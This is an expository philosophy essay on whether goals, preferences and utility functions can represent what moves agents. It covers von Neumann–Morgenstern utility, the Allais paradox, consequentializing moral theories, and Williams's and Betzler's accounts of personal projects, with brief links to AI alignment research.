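# Whether goals or utility functions can fully represent what moves intelligent agents

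## Goals, preferences and utility functions, and three senses of representing an agent

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses and acts, such as a person, software that plans and carries out tasks, or arguably an animal or a company. Economists, decision theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe an agent by a goal, a ranking of outcomes, or a function that gives each outcome a number, and they treat the agent's behaviour as an attempt to do as well as possible by that standard. Many philosophers of practical reason (the field that studies how people decide what to do and what reasons they have for it) think this description leaves something out. People keep promises that no longer serve them and give decades to a cause, and it is not obvious that numbers attached to outcomes represent what moves them.

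### The terms

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about and that counts as success when reached. The goal of getting a cup of coffee to an upstairs office, for example, divides possible futures into those where the coffee arrives and those where it doesn't. It doesn't rank one failure above another, or a hot cup above a lukewarm one. A preference is an attitude that ranks one option or outcome above another, and somebody can prefer tea to water without trying to get either. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options have a higher expected value, which is the average of their outcomes' numbers weighted by probability. In course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, goals separate happy states from unhappy ones, while a utility function gives each state a degree of happiness. "Happiness" is a loose term here, since the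 numbers can reflect anything the agent cares about.

In machine learning, a reward function is the numerical signal that scores a learning agent's steps during training. Reward is easy to confuse with utility because both are numbers that somebody wants to be large, but reward is part of the training set-up, and an agent need not end up pursuing it. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their own utility once in use, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

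Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Janet, who craves a mango but won't go to the shop for one, still desires it, because she would get one if it were less trouble. The reference to belief excludes tics: a woman with a stutter tends to stutter, but not because she believes her actions will bring stuttering about. Even so, the definition may count too much as desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and who, out of nerves, starts to serve that way. The definition may also exclude some real desires, since people seem able to wish that they had never been born, which no action could bring about.

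Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to things appearing good, to the way a person's attention keeps returning to reasons for having something, or to a kind of learning driven by reward. If desires are dispositions to act, then choices are good evidence of them, and a utility function that summarizes someone's choices captures much of what they desire. But if desire consists partly in feeling and attention, two people with different desires could make the same choices.

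### Beliefs, desires and actions

Philosophers usually explain an action by pairing a desire with a belief. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a standard example in which a desire for coffee, together with the belief that the drink in front of me is coffee, causes me to drink from the mug. The desire determines what counts as success, which here is drinking some coffee, and the belief guides my choice of means. If I come to believe that the mug is empty and that there is a pot of coffee in the kitchen, the same desire leads me to go to the kitchen.

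Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. If the mug turns out to hold tea, I should change my mistaken belief, but nothing is wrong with my desire for coffee, and satisfying it requires changing the situation. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes beliefs as having the function of matching how things are, and desires as having the function of getting things to match them. "Desire" here covers nearly any state that motivates, and Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that such an account identifies desire by its role in producing action, not by any particular feeling.

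Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire model its modern form in 1963, arguing that the reasons for which people act also cause their actions. Elizabeth Anscombe had argued a few years earlier that asking why someone acted, in the relevant sense, calls for reasons and not causes. A separate, older dispute is about whether action always requires a desire. Sylvan and Chang, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, describe someone who congratulates a nemesis on an award and explains that it was the decent thing to do. Humeans, who follow David Hume in holding that belief alone never moves anyone, look for a desire behind the act, such as a desire to be decent or perhaps to be liked. Anti-Humeans reply that the belief about decency can motivate by itself, and that there may be no desire identifiable apart from that belief. A utility function could match the person's choice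 on either view, but if the anti-Humeans are right, the belief-desire model misdescribes how the choice came about.

### How preferences yield numbers

Decision theory refines the belief-desire model by replacing beliefs with probabilities and desires with utilities. Using utilities requires a way to measure how strongly a person wants things. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli took utility to be the satisfaction that money brings and proposed that it grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so an extra coin brings less satisfaction to a richer person. But people differ in what satisfies them, and Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that it is not clear that anyone can determine their own precise utilities by introspection.

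A ranking of outcomes does not give enough information to choose between gambles. Suppose someone numbers four outcomes 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. An even chance of the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it the better choice.

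John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got round this in 1944 by starting from preferences between gambles, which they called lotteries. Their theorem, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents, rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. (Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this.)
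- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then the agent likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some mixture of chances of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then this order survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

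An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. If we assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, we can find the utility of tea by offering her a choice between tea for certain and a gamble that yields coffee with some probability and water otherwise. We vary the probability until she is indifferent. (Continuity guarantees that such a point exists.) If she is indifferent when the probability of coffee is 70%, tea has a utility of 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With water at 1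 and coffee at 5, tea would be at 3.8, still seven tenths of the way from water to coffee. In general, multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. For the same reason, the numbers do not allow comparisons between people, and someone else with the same 0, 0.7 and 1 might get little enjoyment from any of the three drinks.

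People's preferences can violate the axioms, and the theorem does not cover those that do. A well-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences. The pair violates independence, but many people who are drawn to it do not think themselves irrational, because getting nothing seems worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure than when the gamble was always likely to fail.

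Bernoulli started with a quantity of satisfaction and derived advice about gambles from it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and derived the numbers from them. Their theorem does not imply that the coffee drinker has the number 0.7 in her head, or that she multiplies and adds before she orders. She can satisfy the axioms perfectly even if her utility function is opaque to her, in Buchak's phrase. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices where the probabilities are not given, and derived both a probability function and a utility function from preferences. An agent need not have these numbers in her head or calculate with them either.

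### Fitting, predicting and explaining

The claim that a utility function represents an agent can therefore be weak or strong. In the weakest sense, it means that some function yields the same choices the agent makes, even if an observer could only have found that function after seeing the choices. The utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 represent the drinker's choices so far in this sense.

Predicting new choices is more demanding, because the observer must fix the function before seeing them. Suppose the same person must choose between an even chance of tea or water and a 40% chance of coffee, otherwise water. The gambles have expected utilities of 0.35 and 0.4, so the function predicts that she will take the coffee gamble. If she takes the tea gamble, the forecast has failed, even if one could perhaps recover a fit afterward by adjusting the numbers or redescribing her options.

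In the strongest sense, the function explains the choices because it corresponds to the states and reasoning that produce them. Objections to utility functions differ in which of these senses they attack, and some attack more than one. If outcomes are just sums of money, Allais's case rules out a fit and therefore any accurate forecast for the people concerned. An argument that somebody kept a promise without weighing the results mainly challenges the claim that the function explains the choice. An economist who only wants to predict how much coffee a town will buy could accept that argument and keep using utility functions.

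Philosophers of decision theory are similarly divided. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Most philosophers favour the mentalistic reading because they want decision theory to give the reasons for a choice as well as summarise it. Thoma disagrees, because ordinary explanations mention coarse desires, such as wanting some coffee, while the preferences in a decision-theoretic model concern much more specific outcomes, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left in the pot for a flatmate. Thoma doubts that people generally hold attitudes to anything so specific, even when they choose intentionally and sensibly. Thoma would instead treat preferences as re-descriptions of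 choices and infer the coarse desires from the pattern of those choices. An advantage of this view is that the same model can apply to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a good deal from ours.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* include a reply on behalf of the mentalists. The derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but the hypothesis that they are may be the best explanation of why the preferences are so coherent. This reply has some force, and successful forecasts would add to it, but rival explanations are easy to construct. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, gives five examples in which altered probabilities, paired with a suitable utility function and rule of evaluation, generate the same preferences. The drinks allow a simpler case. Suppose water scores 1,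 tea 1.62 and coffee 2, and the drinker raises each score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, instead of multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results, as in the standard theory. A 70% chance of coffee then comes to about 1.62, the same as tea, and this procedure ranks every gamble over the three drinks as the original one does. Her choices alone could therefore never show which of the two calculations she performs, if she performs either.

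### Why AI researchers took up utility functions

AI researchers had to specify what a machine should try to do, and economics had already worked out a way to do so. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the field as trying to build a "synthetic homo economicus", a real version of the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that the two disciplines share a language of utility and probability. Levine adds two reasons to expect artificial agents to resemble utility maximisers, whether or not anyone designs them that way. The first is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may eliminate such agents. The second is that reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, uses an explicit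 objective.

Work on the risks of AI drew on the same picture. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could excel at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong that beliefs cannot motivate by themselves, for instance because a very intelligent system might never acquire the beliefs that supposedly can.

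Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that four theses about preferences dominate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The first describes human behaviour as roughly maximising preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is a standard of rationality, on which rational agents maximise expected utility and researchers should design and analyse AI systems accordingly. The third and fourth define alignment as satisfying preferences as far as possible, either those of the one person a system serves or the aggregate preferences of the many people it serves. They reject this approach, which they call "preferentist", but think that most work in the field assumes at least two of the four theses.

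The descriptive thesis allows for mistakes. In the most common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the drinker chooses at random. At β = 1 she takes tea over water about two-thirds of the time, at β = 5 about 97% of the time, and as β grows without limit her error rate approaches zero. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, typically uses such a model to infer a reward function from those judgements. The method allows for a person sometimes picking the worse answer by accident, but it still assumes a single scale on which one answer was better.

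## Whether any behaviour can be redescribed as maximising something

The case for utility functions can start from the fact that any agent can be described as maximising expected utility. A history is a complete record of everything that happens, including everything the agent does. If the actual history has a utility of 1 and every other possible history has 0, then each thing the agent does has some chance of leading to the history worth 1, and any alternative has none, so all its acts maximise expected utility. The construction can also cover situations the agent never meets, by listing what it would do in each of them and assigning 1 to every history in which it follows the list.

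This function fits people with the Allais preferences, for whom no assignment of utilities to sums of money works. It also fits agents with circular preferences, so Levine's argument that competition may eliminate them must concern utility functions of a narrower kind, perhaps over possessions. And since nobody can write the function down without already knowing what the agent does or would do, it forecasts nothing. A commenter in the online discussion *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* offers a similar construction, with 1 for doing what the agent wants to do and 0 for doing what it doesn't, and calls the result "as true as it is irrelevant". (Much the same move works for reward functions.)

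### Turning rules into rankings

Moral philosophers have a more serious version of this redescription. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Other theories judge acts by, for example, whether they keep promises or respect rights. To consequentialize such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts when combined with the consequentialist rule. That ranking also fits the choices of an agent who always obeys the theory.

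The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with a theory on which acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills that we abide by the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist replacement leaves out God's will and ranks one outcome above another if and only if the agent violates the Commandments in the second but not in the first. Both theories forbid murder and lying, but for different reasons. Lying is wrong on the original theory because God wills us not to lie, and on the replacement because its outcome ranks below the one in which the agent violates no commandment. For this to work, an outcome has to include everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including the act itself as well as its later effects.

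Promise-keeping is harder to redescribe as maximising something. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think it would be wrong for him to break it. But if every broken promise counts −1, the outcome is worth −2 if Abe keeps his promise and −1 if he breaks it, so breaking it ranks higher. Giving every broken promise a larger negative value doesn't help, since two will still be worse than one.

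The usual solution is to give each agent a different ranking. Abe's ranking can count each of his own broken promises as −3 and each of other people's as −1. Keeping his promise still comes to −2, but breaking it now comes to −3. A bystander's ranking can still treat all three promises alike. Douglas Portmore, one of the main defenders of consequentializing, thinks Abe's ranking is justified independently of the answer it gives. He holds that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, so Abe has good reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word.

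If Abe may not break his promise even to prevent any number of other breaches, no finite weight on his own breach is large enough. An infinite weight conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose someone prefers being honest and getting a cake to being honest and getting none, and prefers either to lying. Continuity requires that she find some gamble between lying and honesty with cake exactly as good as honesty without cake. But if lying is infinitely bad, the gamble is worse than honesty without cake when it carries any chance of lying, and better when it carries none. No ordinary numbers for the three outcomes can therefore represent her preferences between such gambles.

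Time raises a similar difficulty. Suppose that unless I lie today, I will lie both tomorrow and the day after. A strict rule against lying still forbids today's lie, so today's ranking must give extra weight to a lie told today, and tomorrow's to a lie told tomorrow. A single, stable utility function still seems able to represent the rule, at least where the agent knows what each choice will lead to, although another commenter in the same discussion concludes that none can. Let a lie today count −1, a lie tomorrow −1/3, a lie the day after −1/9, and so on. With at most one lie a day, each lie outweighs all the later ones combined, so maximising the same function rules out lying on each day as it arrives. But this function makes future honesty matter less and less, and few people who refuse to lie would describe their attitude that way.

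The encyclopedia also gives a general recipe, which it calls the Footian Procedure after the philosopher Philippa Foot. The procedure ranks the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that the theory forbids. If, according to the theory, we have more moral reason to do one permitted act than another, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the same order. The resulting ranking predicts the behaviour of someone who conscientiously follows the theory just as well as the theory does, but it has no independent content, because one must consult the theory to find out how anything ranks.

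### The last apple

All of these methods put facts about the act into the outcome. Amartya Sen, who argued that people act on commitments as well as on their own goals, gave an example that shows how much this can matter. A bowl of fruit goes round the table and has one apple left when it reaches a guest. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

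If the outcomes are just "apple" and "nothing", no ranking fits both of her choices, because the first puts nothing above apple and the second puts apple above nothing. Her choice depends on what else is on offer, which economists call menu-dependence. Redescribing the outcomes to include whether the apple she takes is the last one removes the conflict. If taking the last apple has a utility of 0, taking nothing 1, and taking an apple while another remains 2, she maximises utility in both cases.

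This redescription is reasonable, since politeness is plainly what she has in mind. But the method doesn't require the observer to use distinctions the guest has in mind. An observer could also explain a guest who takes apples at random by distinguishing the apple at 8.02 from the apple at 8.03. If any difference between two situations may count as a difference between outcomes, no choices can conflict, and the claim that the guest maximises utility is as empty as it was for histories worth 1 or 0. A natural limit is to separate two outcomes only if the agent cares about the difference. That seems right, but an observer can then no longer tell from her choices alone whether she has a utility function, and must first find out what she cares about.

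A redescription can also be tested by what it predicts. If she dislikes "taking the last one", she should also leave the last biscuit, and she should take the apple if she is alone in the kitchen. An observer who settled on that description after seeing only her choices about apples could be wrong about both. A theory that describes her outcomes only as "8.02 apple" and "8.03 apple" makes no prediction about what she will do with biscuits.

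Including more about the situation in each outcome also makes the guest's utilities depend more on comparisons between options she could never be offered together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires her to have preferences between all her outcomes, including between taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains, but no single bowl can offer her both.

### Theories that resist

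Some philosophers have speculated that every moral theory can take consequentialist form. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that this is false on a definition meant to make things easy for the consequentialist. The outcome of each act is an entire possible world, and every choice is between a finite number of worlds. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the theory permits all the top-ranked options and no others. Brown shows that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

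- Agent neutrality: given the same options, the theory permits the same ones whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, the theory permits at least one option.
- Dominance: if the theory permits x and forbids y in one choice, it forbids y in every choice that includes x.

One half of the proof builds the ranking from choices between pairs. Here y counts as at least as good as x if the theory permits y when x is the only alternative. There are no dilemmas, so every pair gets a ranking. The ranking would fail if it contained a circle, in which y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but x is better than z. When all three are available, dominance rules out z, because the theory forbids z when the only alternative is x. If the theory permitted y among the three while forbidding z, dominance would also rule out z in the choice between y and z. But the theory permits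 z in that choice, so it must forbid y among the three. The same reasoning then eliminates x. This leaves no permitted option, which contradicts the ban on dilemmas, so there can be no circle.

Abe's theory fails agent neutrality, but that doesn't prevent him from having a utility function, because the function only has to fit one person's choices. Dominance matters more for single agents. Brown's clearest example of a theory that violates it is a version of satisficing, the view that a good enough option is permissible even if it isn't the best. Suppose an option is right if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. When the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the agent may choose 100 but not 80. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold drops to 80 and she may choose either 100 or 80. No fixed ranking allows 80 to be wrong in the first case and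 permissible in the second when 100 is available in both.

The guest breaks dominance in the same way if her outcomes are just "apple" and "nothing". She doesn't if outcomes are whole worlds, because a world in which the bowl ends up empty differs from one in which an apple remains. The satisficer still breaks dominance when outcomes are whole worlds, since Brown allows the same world to appear in different sets of options. One could defend her by saying that what else was available is itself a fact about each world, but then no world would belong to two sets of options and dominance would never apply. Brown concedes a similar point about agent neutrality, which would rule nothing out if no two people could ever face the same worlds.

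Brown considers letting the ranking vary with the agent or the set of options, but rejects this because the result is never unique. What Abe and Bert should each do doesn't depend on how Abe's outcomes rank against Bert's, so many combined rankings fit equally well, and none can be singled out as *the* good that everyone ought to maximise. This is a fair objection to a moral theory on which everyone should maximise a single thing, but it is much weaker against an economist who wants some function that fits and can already rescale utilities at will.

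Moral dilemmas are the remaining obstacle. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, discusses David, who has forgetfully promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5pm. On some theories, whatever he does is wrong. Dreier, another defender of consequentializing, replies that such theories are implausible, so failing to capture them is no loss. Martin Peterson would capture them with a circular ranking, in which some alternative always beats whatever the agent does, but this gives up the transitivity that Brown requires, as do von Neumann and Morgenstern.

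Suikkanen finds five other ways to build dilemmas into consequentialism, and argues that all of them put the dilemmas in the wrong places unless one adds assumptions that have little independent support. For example, one could say that keeping promises and avoiding harm are values that cannot be compared, and that acts are wrong if their outcomes are unranked. But then, if a demon will inflict twenty years of agony on your friend if you meet her as promised, even staying at home is wrong. One could instead permit only options whose outcomes are good enough. Someone who must either let one person break an arm or let five billion people die would then have no permissible option, though the right choice is obvious. A rule that permits an option only if it is at least 15% better than the rest makes it wrong to buy any of several similar chocolate bars. In each case one can adjust the values or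 thresholds until the dilemmas match our intuitions, but the only reason for the adjustments is then the intuitions themselves.

Dilemmas are less of a problem for representing agents. David will call his wife, his friend or nobody, and a utility function can fit whichever he does. But it won't show that he thinks he has done wrong and would have thought so whatever he did.

### What a matching ranking leaves out

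Redescribing a moral theory as consequentialist may lose something even if the new version agrees with the original about every act. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, grants that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart and asks why anyone should adopt it. Portmore answers that the counterpart keeps a very plausible idea, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, without the repugnant verdicts of utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise total happiness. Dreier argues that two theories that agree about every act differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Schroeder points out that these answers are incompatible, because the counterpart can't be more attractive than the original if they are the same theory.

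Dreier's view depends on the claim that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from what we should choose. If you say that equality makes acts right and I say that it makes outcomes good, but equality affects our verdicts in exactly the same way, it is hard to see what we disagree about. Schroeder replies with a view that Robert Nozick described, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can offset another's loss, whereas the ban only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this view has grounds for calling only the happiness "good", and she can say that some acts are better but wrong, as when a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. A single ranking might put this act just below the line of permissibility,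 next to giving slightly too little to charity, and the difference between them would be hard to see.

Schroeder thinks this has practical effects. Cost-effectiveness analyses of health care could account for how benefits are distributed, but economists rarely include this, even when they agree that distribution matters. The simplest form of the analysis, which adds up benefits, has become the default.

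Critics also say that consequentializers get the order of explanation backwards. W. D. Ross and others held that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. Portmore thinks instead that people's reasons for acting come from their reasons for preferring outcomes, because whenever they act intentionally they are trying to make the world go some way, if only a way that includes their doing the thing in question. Christopher Howard objects that this gives the wrong explanation of why you shouldn't kill one person to stop the mafia from killing five. It seems to appeal to your wish to keep your own hands clean, when what matters is the value of the person you would kill. In the encyclopedia's reply on behalf of consequentializers, you ought to prefer not killing her because of her value, and this preference explains why killing her is wrong. I think that reply answers the charge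 of self-indulgence, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to involve preferences.

When the dispute is about an agent, it is partly about psychology. Abe may keep his promise because he prefers the outcome in which he keeps it, or he may prefer that outcome because he made the promise. A utility function could fit and predict his choices in either case.

Paul Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that redescribing some moral theories as maximising can lose their verdicts as well as their explanations. For Aristotle and Kant, on Hurley's reading, acting rightly includes acting for the right reasons. A gangster who pays for his coffee because of a security camera does the same type of thing as an honest customer, but he doesn't act justly. A ranking of outcomes based only on whether he pays misses this verdict. If the ranking also includes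 his reasons, the top outcome is the one in which he does the right thing for the reasons that Aristotle or Kant gave, so the ranking only restates the original theory.

The gangster also shows why reasons matter for predicting behaviour. He may leave without paying if he learns that the camera is broken, and he will keep the extra if the barista gives him too much change. The honest customer will do neither. An observer who sees both of them in these situations can fit a different utility function to each, so the example doesn't rule out representing them with utility functions. But an observer who has only seen them pay for coffee can't tell which function to use for each without knowing why they paid.

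Hurley traces part of the appeal of consequentializing to an ambiguity in the idea of bringing something about. When I keep a promise, I bring it about that I keep a promise, in the sense that anyone who does something brings it about that they have done it. It doesn't follow that I keep the promise for the sake of that outcome. Portmore's premise that action always aims at some state of the world makes this inference look natural, but people who reject the premise need not accept the inference.

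Maximising can also be redescribed as rule-following. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, notes that a long enough list of dos and don'ts can reproduce any set of verdicts, including a utilitarian's. Similarly, one could describe a chess program that maximises its estimated chance of winning as following a huge list of rules, one for each position. If that description is no evidence that the program follows rules, then a utility function that matches a promise-keeper's behaviour is no evidence that the promise-keeper maximises anything.

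### Claims that could turn out false

The claim that agents maximise a utility function is substantial only if it rules out some behaviour. A defender could restrict outcomes to things like money and apples, in which case the Allais preferences and the polite guest are counterexamples. Or they could allow any outcomes but fix their descriptions and utilities before looking at new choices. Both versions are testable, and many people's behaviour presumably doesn't fit the first but comes closer to fitting the second.

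Peli Grietzer proposes a different kind of restriction in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on rational action and AI. Grietzer accepts that any way of acting can be rewritten as a utility function, but asks what the function is sensitive to. Suppose two complete histories of the world differ only in whether an agent performs some act. Grietzer calls the agent a consequentialist if her ideal reasoning is an expected-utility calculation that gives both histories nearly the same utility, so that her acts matter almost entirely because of what they lead to.

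The function that gives 1 to the actual history fails as badly as possible, because changing a single act lowers the value from 1 to 0. Somebody who wants the town's children vaccinated passes if it matters little to her whether she or a colleague gives the injections. The polite guest seems to fail, because she minds taking the last apple but might happily eat it if the host put it on her plate. Abe fails too if he minds breaking his promise much more than having a flat tyre stop him from keeping it.

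Grietzer's test gives the right result in most of the cases above, and it explains why building acts into outcomes felt like cheating. But "nearly the same" needs a scale, presumably set by how much other differences between histories matter to the agent, and it is not always clear what it means to remove an act while holding everything else fixed. Because the test concerns the agent's ideal reasoning, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether she passes. The test also implies that some apparently goal-directed people are not consequentialists. A woman who wants to write a novel would not be satisfied if an identical manuscript appeared on her desk, so the value of a history depends heavily on whether she does the writing. She is therefore not a consequentialist about her novel, even though finishing it looks like a clear goal.

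## Personal projects and the attitudes involved in valuing something

Philosophers use the term "personal project" for a long-running engagement that a person values for its own sake and that gives her special reasons. Careers, hobbies and causes can all be personal projects. A novelist has such a project if she would be dismayed to find her manuscript already finished on her desk. Bernard Williams made the idea prominent in ethics by using it against utilitarianism in his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Williams was attacking a theory of right action, but his examples also bear on whether a ranking of outcomes can represent someone who has a project.

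### Williams on projects and integrity

Williams thought utilitarians tended to divide human desires into selfish wants and general benevolence, with very little in between. He placed a wide range of commitments between the two, including those to a person, a cause, a career or the pursuit of danger. None of these is a way of pursuing happiness, though they may well make people happy. Happiness depends on people first wanting other things.

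In later work Williams called the deepest of these commitments ground projects, and explained them through categorical desires. Most desires, such as wanting breakfast tomorrow, presuppose that one will be alive. A categorical desire gives someone a reason to go on living. In Piper's *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is a categorical desire that is closely tied to the agent's existence, gives life meaning, propels the agent into the future and may conflict radically with morality. It need not be selfish, and it can centre on one other person.

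Williams's best-known example is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the job will then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

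Suppose that the research does harm worth −10 with the zealous chemist in the job and −6 with George in it, and that the salary is worth +3 to George's family. Taking the job then comes to −3 and refusing it to −10, so a utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. (He is less sure about a companion case, in which a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives from execution by shooting a twentieth himself. There he supposes that the utilitarian is probably right, but not obviously right.)

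The sum leaves out how George would feel about the work, but that can be added. If the job would cause him distress worth −2, taking it comes to −5 and is still better. If the distress is worth −8, taking it comes to −11 and he should refuse. Williams rejects this revision because George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and so isn't just an unpleasant experience like a headache. If a drug could remove the distress, then by the revised sum George should take the drug and then the job, but he would presumably think that the drug made things worse. Williams also argues that utilitarians shouldn't count such distress at all. If taking the job is otherwise best, the distress is irrational by their own standards, and if they count irrational distress, they must also count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority.

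Williams's deeper complaint is that other people's projects determine what George should do. The zealous chemist's ambitions make it right for George to take the job, and without them it might be wrong. George has to treat a conviction he has built his life around as one satisfaction among many, and give it up if that would increase the total. Williams calls this an attack on his integrity, because it cuts George off from the convictions his actions come from. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) thinks Williams gives ground projects too much protection. People often form them when young, in a particular family or class, and can hardly be autonomous if they never examine them. Women's demands for equality disrupted many men's ground projects, but that was not a good reason to resist those demands.

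Williams's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to utility functions, because a utilitarian has to add up everyone's satisfactions impartially and George's own utility function doesn't. It could include a penalty of 8 for doing weapons research himself, much as Abe's ranking gave extra weight to his own broken promises. Taking the job would then come to −11, without counting any distress. Smart wouldn't have called this utilitarianism, since he refused to count "the state of having just kept a promise" as a consequence, but it is a valid utility function and it fits George's refusal. If it misses something, it must be something about why he refuses or what goes along with refusing.

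### What makes something a personal project

Williams introduced commitments largely through examples, and the philosopher Monika Betzler has tried since 2013 to say more exactly what they have in common. Betzler (2025), in *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, proposes that projects resemble one another in the reasons they give to those who pursue them. They can't all share a single value, because a hairdresser may care about making people feel beautiful and a chess player about the intellectual interest of guessing an opponent's strategy.

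Some of the reasons a personal project provides are reasons for action. In Betzler's example, Anna's project is saving the rainforest. She sees reasons to do many different kinds of thing repeatedly, not just to hand out flyers once or every week. These include rallying support, taking part in negotiations with the Brazilian government and selling herbs from the rainforest to draw attention to it. Selling herbs and handing out flyers both belong to the project because of the values and norms that make up Anna's idea of what preserving the rainforest involves, even if the herb sales don't pay for the flyers.

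A project also gives reasons for emotions. Anna has reason to be angry when big companies threaten the forest, to feel solidarity with others who defend it, and to be disappointed if the campaign goes badly. She may also have reason to feel proud or ashamed, depending on how well she pursues the project. A preference for a world with more rainforest would explain much of what Anna does, but it wouldn't explain why she should be ashamed of a lazy month if the forest came to no harm.

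Betzler identifies four features of these reasons. They are agent-relative, meaning they are reasons for Anna and not for everyone, although other people may have their own reasons to protect the rainforest. They are diachronic because they call for action over many years and for emotions about the past as well as the future. They are modally stringent because they would still have been reasons if the campaign had been somewhat less successful, or Anna somewhat less committed. (Betzler adds that they are partly exclusionary, meaning they are reasons to disregard some competing considerations.) They are also non-instrumental because Anna values pursuing the project for its own sake, not just completing it.

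This last feature seems to suit novelists better than campaigners. If governments agreed to protect the whole rainforest, Anna ought to be delighted, even though she would have much less left to do. If she secretly hoped the threat would continue so that she could keep fighting it, she would have lost sight of what the campaign was for. Betzler's account doesn't require anything so perverse, since a person can value both the pursuit and the result. But the balance between them clearly varies from project to project.

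Another of Betzler's examples, Beth, shows how a project differs from a goal. Beth has finished a novel after five years of work. If she had only the goal of completing a novel, it would give her no further reasons now that she has achieved it. Her project is complete in the sense that she is no longer writing, but it still gives her reasons to be proud of the book, to worry about whether it will find readers, to help with the marketing, and to plan her next novel differently in light of what she learned. Even if she is simply glad to be rid of the project, it is still what she has reason to be glad about.

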